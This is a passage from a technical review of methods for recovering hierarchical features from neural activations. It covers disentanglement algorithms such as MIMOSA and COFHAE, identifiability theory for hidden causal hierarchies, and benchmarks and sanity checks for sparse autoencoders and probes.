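| Chopsticks, depth 3, intercept | 0.98 | 98% | 0 |
| Chopsticks, depth 3, slope | 0.95 | 98% | 0 |
| Chopsticks, depth 3, both | 0.94 | 82% | 0 |
| Chopsticks, depth 3, one or the other | 0.93 | 75% | 2.4 |

MIMOSA failed only on the most branched tree, which has 14 nodes. It usually missed two or three of the eight nodes at the deepest level. Each of those eight holds only about 4% to 5% of the data, and MIMOSA discards any patch with less than 2%, so a branch that breaks into a few fragments could disappear entirely.

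Ross and Doshi-Velez compared COFHAE with six flat models: an ordinary autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE, JointVAE and CascadeVAE. They gave JointVAE and CascadeVAE, which also have categorical variables, the true structure of those variables. COFHAE had the highest conditional score on all nine datasets and was nearly perfect on six. It scored lower on Spaceshapes and on the two Chopsticks datasets where MIMOSA discarded the most data. Strengthening the independence penalty often made the flat models worse, as expected if the true variables are nested.

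An ablation on one depth-2 dataset started from a flat autoencoder and added the true tree, then the true branch for each input. Each addition raised the score. Adding FactorVAE's ordinary penalty to these didn't help, but adding the conditional penalty brought the model close to one trained directly on the true variables. The conditional penalty didn't achieve this when the model had the tree but not the branch for each input. On the other datasets, the ordinary penalty sometimes helped, but the conditional one tended to help more.

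These datasets are much cleaner than a network's activations. In preliminary tests, adding noise made MIMOSA mistake one-dimensional patches for two- or three-dimensional ones, because noisy points around a line fill the space beside it. The researchers could have adjusted the settings, but someone without the true tree would have nothing to check the adjustments against.

A more basic problem with applying MIMOSA to a language model's activations is that it assumes each input follows a single path down one tree, whereas a sentence can be about a dog, in French and in the past tense at once. With only 50 features, ten of them active at a time, there are about 10 billion possible combinations, and each would form its own ten-dimensional patch. MIMOSA needs many neighbouring points from the same patch, and no dataset would contain enough of them. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest extending MIMOSA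 to allow several categorical choices at each node. SAEs avoid the problem by treating an activation as a sum of separate features, so their training data doesn't need to include every combination.

### Why different trees can fit the same data

MIMOSA gets a perfect result on Spaceshapes, but it doesn't identify that moons, stars and ships share the same two position variables. Its tree begins with the choice of shape and gives each shape its own copy of those variables, as the algorithm does whenever there are several patches at the top level. This duplication resembles feature splitting in SAEs.

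Position has the same distribution for every shape, so the images are the same whether the position is drawn before the shape or drawn afterwards from that shape's own copy of the position variable. Phase, shine and angle can also be merged into a single top-level variable without losing information, because only one of the three is active in any image.

| Arrangement | Continuous variables in the tree | Needed for one image |
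|---|---|---|
| As designed | 6 | 3 or 4 |
| Position copied for each shape | 10 | 3 or 4 |
| Phase, shine and angle merged | 4 | 3 or 4 |

A rule that prefers the tree with the fewest variables would avoid the copied positions, but it would choose the merged arrangement, which treats a moon's phase and a ship's angle as a single variable.

Ross and Doshi-Velez propose choosing the representation that gives the shortest description of the data. Suppose 7/8 of the data lie on a one-dimensional patch and 1/8 on an eight-dimensional one, and each number takes 32 bits. A flat code needs eight numbers, or 256 bits, for every example. A hierarchical code needs one bit to identify the patch and then one or eight numbers, which averages 61 bits. This saving is a good reason to use a hierarchy, but it doesn't determine where in the tree each variable belongs. All three Spaceshapes arrangements need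 the same three or four numbers per image, so any difference in total length would have to come from the description of the decoder.

### Independent factors are not unique

Independence alone doesn't determine the factors, even when they aren't nested. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised learning of disentangled factors is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

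The argument is easy to follow with two independent normal variables of equal variance, say the horizontal position x and vertical position y of a dot. The diagonal coordinates

u = (x + y)/√2 and w = (x − y)/√2

are also independent and normal, with the same variance. A decoder that expects u and w can undo the rotation and draw exactly the same images. The total correlation is zero either way, so neither the images nor the penalty can show which pair generated the data. In his thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Locatello spells out the consequence. Changing one variable in either description changes all the variables in the other, so a representation that is disentangled for one description must be entangled for the other.

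The result doesn't depend on the special symmetry of normal variables. If x and y are independent and uniform, we can convert each to a normal variable, rotate the pair and convert the results back to uniform variables. The new variables are also independent of each other, and each depends on both x and y. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, states that the theorem covers only independent factors but predicts a similar result for dependent ones. It also says that the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, where a method's built-in preferences may happen to suit the data.

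Locatello and colleagues found experimentally that the methods enforced the properties their losses encourage, but there seemed to be no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

The same problem arises in nested data wherever a branch has more than one continuous variable. Even if COFHAE has found the right branch for every moon, a scrambled version of the moon's position can satisfy the independence penalty as well as the position itself. Ross and Doshi-Velez give this as a possible reason for COFHAE's lower scores on Spaceshapes and on the Chopsticks variants where both slope and intercept vary. Its scores also tended to drop when they drew the variables from normal distributions, which allow the simple rotation.

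SAEs assume sparsity instead, which can rule out rotations because a rotated code usually has more active dimensions. But sparsity can also favor the wrong features, as happens in absorption, and SAEs of different sizes still learn different features.

### Hidden parents without a trace

A related question in causal discovery is when observed data determine a hierarchy of hidden variables. In these causal models, an arrow means that one variable influences another, and often only the bottom variables are observed.

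Suppose a hidden variable "animal" influences the hidden variables "dog" and "cat", and these influence which words appear in a text. No word depends directly on "animal". If 6% of texts have "dog" on, 4% have "cat" on, and 90% have neither, a model without "animal" can use these three probabilities directly and predict exactly the same texts, so collecting more texts wouldn't help distinguish the two models. Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, state more generally that, without further assumptions, we can sum out a hidden variable that has no observed children without changing the probability of the data. A word such as "creature", which appears in texts about any kind of animal, would give "animal" an observed child.

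Hidden variables can leave a trace if we restrict how they influence the data. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives the simplest case, in which four observed variables are each a multiple of one hidden variable plus independent noise. If cᵢⱼ is the covariance between variables i and j, then

c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃

because each product contains the same four multipliers.

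Now suppose a hidden variable D measures how much a text is about dogs and influences the counts of "leash" and "bark", while a second hidden variable C measures how much it is about cats and influences the counts of "purr" and "litter". Let D and C have variance 1 and covariance 0.64, and let each count be D or C plus noise. If we number the words in this order, c₁₂ and c₃₄ are 1 and the other four covariances are 0.64. The three products are 1, 0.41 and 0.41. They aren't all equal, so one hidden variable can't explain the four words. The product that differs from the other two, c₁₂c₃₄, pairs the words that share a hidden variable.

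The covariance of 0.64 between D and C might come from a common parent, "pets", that influences each with strength 0.8 (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or from an arrow from D to C with strength 0.64. If the variables are normally distributed, both explanations give the same data distribution, so two hidden children aren't enough to reveal this parent.

*Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (2022) shows that, when all influences are linear, a hidden variable such as "pets" can be revealed if it has more children. The main requirement for a single hidden variable is two pure children (children with no other parent) and two further neighbours. These children and neighbours may also be hidden. If "pets" had four hidden children, such as dogs, cats, rabbits and horses, the rule about equal products would also apply to them and could be checked using the words. Even then, the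 method recovers the graph only up to an equivalence class, in which some arrows could point either way.

### Conditions for recovering a hidden hierarchy

*Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extends such results to nonlinear influences. Each hidden variable must have at least two pure children. Without them, two hidden variables that influence exactly the same things can't be separated. No directed path may connect siblings, because a direct influence is hard to distinguish from one that passes through a sibling. The observed data must also determine every hidden variable and noise term through a smooth function. Under these and some technical conditions, the data determine the graph, and they determine each hidden variable up to an invertible change of scale.

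In *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Latent Hierarchical Causal Models*, Prashant, Ng and colleagues (2024) drop the requirement that the data determine the hidden variables exactly. They keep the requirement of two pure children and add that a hidden variable must be the same number of steps from all of its observed descendants. Their theorem covers recovering the graph, not the values of the hidden variables. They tested the method on synthetic data and used it to learn a hierarchy from images.

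Lee and Gu study binary hidden variables and place no restriction on how these influence one another. They show that, when the observed variables are categorical, every hidden variable needs at least three observed children. The observed children of one hidden variable also must not all be children of another.

Their example of the last condition has two independent hidden variables, H₁ and H₂, each on with probability 0.4. Everything that H₂ influences also depends on H₁. We can therefore replace H₂ with a new variable that equals H₂ when H₁ is off and the opposite of H₂ when H₁ is on, and adjust the influences on the data to match. The observed data stay the same, but the new variable depends on H₁, since it is on with probability 0.4 when H₁ is off and 0.6 when H₁ is on. The data therefore can't determine whether the two hidden variables are independent.

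They also simulated data with three hidden and eight observed variables and counted how many of the three possible edges among the hidden variables were wrong. When the data met their conditions, the average fell from 0.57 wrong edges with 1,000 samples to 0.38 with 10,000. With the same increase in samples, the average barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.77, when one hidden variable had too few observed children, and rose from 1.46 to 1.66 when one had too many.

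### Do language-model activations meet these conditions?

Pure children are unlikely if the observed variables are the entries of an activation, because a feature's direction usually has some component along almost every entry. Nearly every feature therefore influences nearly every entry, and the features share the same observed children. The pure-children assumption is meant to exclude this case, which Lee and Gu show is unidentifiable for on/off variables. The theorem of Kong and colleagues has a further difficulty if a network represents more freely varying features than an activation has entries, because no smooth function can then recover them all.

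Words are more plausible as pure children. Kong and colleagues say that the assumption holds naturally in language, among other fields, but they don't test this. The word "bark", for example, appears in texts about trees as well as dogs, so it may not be a pure child. A hierarchy recovered from words would also be a hierarchy in the text, and the network may not represent it.

A hierarchy of categories inherently breaks other conditions. Lee and Gu assume that every combination of hidden variables sometimes occurs, but "dog" never occurs without "animal". Prashant and colleagues' theorem requires equal distances, but "creature" is one step from "animal" while "leash" is two steps away, through "dog". Yet "animal" needs a word like "creature" to have an observed child of its own. Most of these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a hierarchy that breaks one may still be recoverable,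 but the corresponding theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Neighbouring tokens might supply extra measurements, since consecutive words often concern the same subject. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for time series such as weather records. Noise between the levels prevents recovery from a single time step, but under further assumptions, 2L + 1 adjacent observations (seven for three layers) can determine L layers of hidden variables together.

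The theorem's proof assumes that past, present and future observations are independent once the current hidden variables are known. In a transformer, later positions read directly from the activations at earlier ones, so two activations can share information unrelated to the current subject. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to activations as it stands.

Researchers who study a network, unlike those who study weather records, can change its activations and observe what happens. Ni explains how such interventions can distinguish causal graphs that observation alone can't. In the earlier example, changing D would change C if there were an arrow from D to C, but not if "pets" were their common parent. In a network, this test requires a direction that represents D and nothing else, which is what these methods are meant to find.

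## Tests against known hierarchies and chance baselines

Most papers that propose a method for recovering a hierarchy also design their own test of it, so their scores are hard to compare. For example, Tree SAE's comparison partly measured the condition that its own loss optimises. A few studies run several methods on the same data and compare the results with a known hierarchy or a chance baseline. Others check whether the usual scores drop when much of an SAE stays random.

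### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations at roughly the scale of a small language model's. Each of the 16,384 features has a fixed, nearly random direction in 768 dimensions. Some overlap is unavoidable with so many directions, and the cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages about 0.15. The researchers estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

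Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees with four levels. Every feature above the bottom level has four children, which makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features per tree. A child can be active only when its parent is, siblings are never active together, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The other 5,504 features have no parent or children. The most common feature is active on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. Weak random correlations link the features, and an average of 34 are active per input.

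Each activation is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a fixed offset. A child's direction represents only what distinguishes it from its parent, like r1 in the animal example. The features are linear by construction, which is the best case for an SAE, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the benchmark as a minimum standard. An SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real network, but a good score doesn't show that a design will work on one.

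They use two scores for recovery. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs latents with true features one to one so that the decoder vectors match the true directions as closely as possible, then averages the absolute cosines of the pairs. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder vector. If P is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and R is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, then

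F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

averaged over all latents. Both scores would reveal the absorbed code in the animal example. The animal latent fires only on animals but misses 40% of them, so its F1 is 0.75. The dog and cat latents have a cosine of 0.71 with r1 and r2, which lowers the MCC from 1 to 0.80.

However, neither score uses the tree, so an SAE could score perfectly on both without indicating which latent is the parent of which. The benchmark therefore tests whether an SAE recovers the nodes of a hierarchy, but not the edges between them.

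### Recovery by SAE design

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs, each with 4,096 latents and an average of 15 to 45 active. They deliberately made the SAEs narrower than the true set of features because they expect the same of any SAE trained on a language model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, notes that the 4,096 most common features extend partway into the bottom level of the trees. Given the sizes of the levels, these features include all 2,688 on the upper three levels but only 1,408 of the 8,192 on the lowest. Most bottom-level children therefore have no latent of their own, and some hedging is to be expected.

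Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best on both scores, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. BatchTopK SAEs fell in between, as did JumpReLU SAEs, which set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. In a set of 35 SAEs that Chanin trained on the same data, the MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When more latents were allowed to be active, they detected a larger share of their features' occurrences but also fired more often when those features were absent, so no setting gave near-perfect detection.

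This ranking agrees with results from real language models. Matryoshka SAEs also did best on most of *SAEBench*'s concept tests, and on GPT-2 small the matching pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction and the most absorption. This agreement makes it more plausible that the artificial data share relevant properties with real activations.

Supervised probes did much better than any SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, and the average F1 was 0.974. A linear readout could therefore recover the information, so overlap between the features doesn't explain why the SAEs missed it. But the gap of about 0.09 overstates the difference in what the two methods learned, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each probe its best F1 while counting a latent as firing at any activation above zero. A latent that fired faintly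 on many wrong inputs would score badly even if a higher threshold could fix it. Tuning the latents' thresholds too would show how much of the gap remains.

### The effect of hierarchy by itself

Because the data are artificial, researchers could remove the hierarchy and leave everything else unchanged, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't report such a test. They vary the overlap, the correlations, and the features' frequency and strength. Their only experiment on hierarchy uses deeper trees, in which each parent has two children and the lowest features are six steps from the root. On these trees, Matryoshka SAEs again recovered the features best, and matching pursuit again had the best reconstruction.

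That variant halves the number of children per parent, adds three levels, and puts 16,256 of the 16,384 features into trees, all at once. We can't tell from it how much nesting contributes to the SAEs' errors compared with overlap or the shortage of latents. Stronger correlations lowered F1 only slightly, and the researchers suspect that hierarchy and overlap matter more. A direct test of nesting would keep every feature's direction and frequency but let children fire without their parents.

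### Matching pursuit and accidental overlap

The experiment on overlap explains why matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct so well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance, even though their MCC and F1 fell, while every other design explained less.

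When there are many more decoder vectors than dimensions, one of them will match the residual, the part of the activation not yet explained, fairly well by chance. With 4,096 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best match typically removes about 2% of the squared length of an unrelated residual. In 256 dimensions it removes between 5% and 6%. If every step removed that much, 25 steps would remove about three quarters of the squared length without using any true features. A standard encoder can't fit these chance matches as easily because it doesn't compute the residual left by the other latents.

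This weakens the evidence from image models in favor of matching pursuit, since better reconstruction was one of its main advantages there. It is also consistent with the success Costa and colleagues reported with their artificial tree, whose perpendicular levels left much less accidental overlap to exploit. The SAEs in SynthSAEBench also used a different version of the method, which took a fixed number of steps and couldn't stop early.

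### Seven requirements for a hierarchy of concepts

Grandien and colleagues start from trained SAEs whose true features nobody knows, so they first define a meaningful hierarchy. In their definition, a parent represents a more general property than its child, and the child's presence typically implies the parent's. They turn this into seven requirements, mostly about when and how strongly latents fire. They measure similarity between images with the image model's embeddings.

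| Requirement | Measure | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent is a coherent concept | Similarity among the images that activate it | Similarity of random images |
| Children are more specific | Child's images are more alike than the parent's | 50% of links |
| Siblings are related | Similarity between siblings' typical images | Average for latents in that SAE |
| Child implies parent | Activation coverage | None given |
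| Parent is at least as strong | Share of joint activations where this holds | 50% |
| Parents are often refined | Share of parent's activations with an active child | None given |
| Strengths rise together | Rank correlation of parent and strongest child | None given |

Grandien and colleagues trained six SAE designs on image representations from three models: CLIP, DINOv2 and Google's Gemma-4 E2B. Each SAE had about 6,144 latents. Only Muchane and colleagues' design stores links between latents. For the other five, Grandien and colleagues linked two latents when a weighted version of coverage was at least 90%, then removed small isolated groups and latents with very many children. The table shows what remained for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

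| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | On the third level or below |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested sets of latents | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Grouped sparsity penalty | 974 | 3 |
| Muchane and colleagues' design | 6,137 | 0 (by construction) |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |

The fourth design, EWG-SAE, puts a different sparsity penalty on each group of latents. The second kind of Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation from its 64 strongest latents, from its 128 strongest, and so on up to the full set, without arranging the latents in a fixed order. The matching pursuit SAE produced no hierarchy, probably because subtracting one latent's contribution makes the encoder less likely to pick another with a similar direction.

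Even the ordinary TopK SAE had sensible groups, in which siblings resembled one another and children were mostly more specific than their parents. But the parent often activated more weakly than the child, and in many groups its activation weakened as the child's grew stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. It resembles the partial absorption in Chanin and colleagues' toy models. Both kinds of Matryoshka SAE reduced complete absorption but not soft absorption.

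In Muchane and colleagues' design, child latents were hardly ever more specific than their parents, although chance would give 50%. Many of the child latents fired on unrelated images, and the measure counts a latent as very general when its images have little in common, so this result doesn't mean that the hierarchy is upside down. The comparison with the other designs is also uneven, because this design's graph includes all its latents, while the other graphs include only pairs that passed the 90% threshold.

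The depth of the second Matryoshka design should also be treated with caution, because specificity rose clearly only from the first level to the second. For about 1,700 of its latents, more than half of the inputs that activated either the latent or its closest sibling activated both, so some of the lower levels may consist of near-duplicates. Some links were also odd. A latent for birds had angels among its children, and one for "pool" had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, presumably because CLIP's training captions use the same word for them.

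Grandien and colleagues conclude that SAEs find features that fit into meaningful but mostly shallow hierarchies, and that absorption remains the main obstacle. The pattern was broadly similar for all three image models. The team checked some of their measures on the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, whose hierarchy comes from WordNet. The child was more specific than the parent in 94% of links.

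That check shows that a true hierarchy scores well, but a false one could too. Photographs of dogs, crystals and scientists are less alike than photographs of dogs alone, so a made-up parent covering all three would pass the specificity test and cover dogs perfectly. Only the similarity of its children would reveal that it was false. The chance levels come from random choices of images, latents or links, so they don't show how much hierarchy the same procedure would find in data that had none.

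### SAE latents and the ImageNet taxonomy

In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Olson, Hinck and colleagues compare latents with a human-made taxonomy. They trained a standard SAE with 12,288 latents on each of DINOv2's 40 layers, using the vector that summarises the whole image. For each latent, they list the ImageNet classes on which it fires and find the lowest node in the taxonomy that contains them all. Ontological coverage is the share of the classes under that node on which the latent fires. A latent that fired on every whale class and no others would score 1. If it also fired on one kind of boat, the lowest common node would be much higher in the taxonomy and would contain many classes on which the latent doesn't fire, so the score would be far lower.

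At layer 24, most latents fired either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. One exception fired on seven kinds of bird, but its coverage was only 0.119, because ImageNet has many more. By layer 36, 90 latents that fired on more than one class had a coverage of 1, including latents for whales, sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, and warships. (The paper's discussion states that early layers align better with the taxonomy, which contradicts these results.)

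Olson and colleagues report no chance baseline, but we can calculate a rough one. If the 1,000 classes form a tree, at most 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs of classes can be complete groups. If all 12,288 latents fired on random pairs, we would expect at most about 12 to match a group exactly, and chance matches with larger groups are less likely. The 90 matches are therefore not due to chance, though they make up less than 1% of the latents.

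Visual similarity is a more serious alternative explanation. Orcas and grey whales look alike, as do many warships, so an SAE that only grouped similar pictures would produce some of the same latents. Comparing against shuffled families like those in *HiPACE* wouldn't rule this out, because shuffling also destroys the visual resemblance. A better test would use categories that don't follow appearance. For example, the taxonomy groups whales with dogs, even though whales look more like sharks.

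### Probes and SAEs on four correlated concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares probes and SAEs on the same sentences and tests whether the SAE features can control the language models. The researchers generated about 380,000 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. These concepts are correlated but not nested. The researchers set the correlation by repeating sentences that combined two chosen values, such as positive sentiment and science.

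They fed the sentences to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and measured how well the best single SAE latent, or the probe, tracked each concept. Their score, also called MCC, correlates activations with labels rather than comparing directions. Probes were clearly better than SAEs until the correlation between the concepts exceeded 0.9. Most SAE latents tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a probe usually needed about ten of them to reach full accuracy.

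The researchers then set the best latent for each concept to five times its maximum and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept. Selectivity is the size of the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on the values of the other concepts. A score of 0.25 means the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one. With seven to nine other values, steering that affected everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The table gives average selectivity for training data with a correlation of 0.1.

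| SAE design | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| SAE trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Steering usually moved the intended concept in the right direction. It also moved other concepts, even though the correlational scores had suggested that the latents were well separated. Steering two latents together produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between latents don't explain the unintended changes. Mueller and colleagues didn't steer with the probes, so the study doesn't show which of the two families gives better control.

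Nested concepts would pose a different problem because one combination never occurs. In the animal example, the correlation between "dog" and "animal" is only 0.44, within the range where the probes in this study still worked well, but there is never a dog that isn't an animal. Mueller and colleagues' data contain every combination unless the two concepts are perfectly correlated.

Their selectivity score would also need to change for a hierarchy, because steering towards "dog" should make "animal" more likely, and the score would count this correct effect as interference. Steering towards "animal" should leave the relative probabilities of "dog" and "cat" unchanged. A suitable test would check for this asymmetry, as Park and colleagues did when they moved from "plant" to "animal" in Gemma's final layer.

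### SAEs with random parts

All these comparisons assume that good scores reflect what an SAE has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. One version freezes the decoder vectors, and another freezes the encoder vectors. In a third, called soft-frozen, each decoder vector can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

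They trained these versions on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents and compared them with fully trained SAEs. The soft-frozen version came close on every measure. With 160 active latents, a JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance when fully trained and 79% when soft-frozen. Given short descriptions of a BatchTopK SAE's latents, a language model could predict when they would fire; its accuracy was 90% for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. On RAVEL, which tests whether changing one fact leaves others intact, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE matched or beat the trained one.

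Training can still move a soft-frozen decoder well away from its random start. Even if a true feature is perpendicular to a latent's starting vector, the latent can turn until its cosine with the feature is 0.6, far higher than the cosine between unrelated directions. These SAEs could therefore have learned rough approximations of the true features. The result shows that common scores hardly distinguish a rough approximation from an accurate feature, but it does not show that a random SAE does as well as a trained one.

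The fully frozen versions are a stricter baseline, and they did clearly worse on some measures. They explained only 58% to 60% of the variance, and with a frozen decoder the RAVEL score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. But when the researchers used one latent to detect a concept such as a profession, the BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder reached the same accuracy as the trained one, 0.70, and the version with a frozen encoder reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a given concept whatever the SAE has learned. There are far more pairs of latents than single latents, so a search for parent and child latents needs this kind of baseline even more.

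### High reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, with an average of 20 active per input, and both numbers matched the data. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE, which keeps exactly 20 latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

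When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. In a hierarchy, this bias would favour general concepts over specific ones, because a parent is always at least as common as its child. The experiment doesn't test this, since its features had no parents or children.

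Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be even harder, because real features are correlated. But their data are harder than real activations in one respect, because the features overlap more. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour is typically about 0.36, more than twice the overlap in SynthSAEBench. The low recovery rates may therefore understate how well SAEs recover real features. The near-perfect result for TopK at least shows that the task was solvable when features were equally common. The experiments also show that an SAE can explain two thirds of the variance with almost entirely wrong features.

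### How reliable the benchmark scores are

Chanin audited six of the scores in *SAEBench*. He repeated each test on one SAE with different random seeds, followed the scores during training, and compared the results of three kinds of test with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data. He left out the absorption score because it diagnoses a specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

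Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal both did badly. These scores measure what else changes when the latents most closely linked to a concept are deleted. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that less training makes a better SAE. On artificial data with ten latents deleted, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with the MCC (−0.03). Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65, but it still ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents deleted, its correlation was −0.64.

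The scores are also noisy. On targeted probe perturbation with 50 deletions, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. In another experiment, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in their number of levels, with three seeds each. On several scores, including spurious correlation removal with five or ten deletions, a different variant scored highest with each seed.

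Given these findings, Matryoshka SAEs' lead on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation is only weak evidence for them. Noise may also explain why the two scores were highest with different prefix weights. The findings don't affect the SAEs' low absorption rate, which the audit didn't cover, or their lead on the artificial features.

The most reliable score in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. On artificial data, sparse probing scores generally rose with the MCC but leveled off early. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCCs differed widely. RAVEL's main score was stable across seeds, but Chanin couldn't check it against ground truth because RAVEL requires a real language model.

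The audit isn't independent of the benchmarks it discusses, because Chanin co-wrote both *SAEBench* and SynthSAEBench. It also uses SynthSAEBench as its ground truth, so if the artificial features differ from real ones in some important way, a score could fail there and still be useful on a language model. The decline during training is stronger evidence in this respect because it appeared on Gemma-2-2B, a real language model.

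### A common test for all three families

None of the studies described here runs probes, SAEs and disentanglement methods on the same nested data. SynthSAEBench comes closest because it tests probes and SAEs on known trees, but it doesn't include a disentanglement method or score the links between features.

A single tree from that benchmark could be a starting point. MIMOSA, the disentanglement method that finds trees from patches of data, requires every input to follow one path. Sibling features in the benchmark are never active together, so at most four of a tree's 85 features are active at once, and they always lie on one path. But the features' strengths would have to change, because active features mostly have strengths around 4 or 5. This would leave gaps between the patches, and MIMOSA finds a link only where patches touch. Letting the strengths run down to zero would close the gaps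 but make weak features harder for SAEs and probes to detect.

Researchers would also need to score every method's links in the same way, such as by the share of true links it finds and the share of its links that are true. Probes get the tree from their training labels, so researchers would have to train them on some branches and test them on others. For SAEs, researchers should apply one rule for finding links to all designs, and also score any links a design stores. A control dataset with the same features but no nesting would show how many false links each method produces. This would catch errors like the one with the French sports texts, where a gated SAE makes one of two unrelated features the child of the other.

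Artificial activations can't show whether a network uses the hierarchy, because no network computes anything from them. To test that, researchers would have to train a small network on nested data and intervene on its activations. They would know the hierarchy in the data but not whether the network had learned it, so a method that failed to find it might be right.
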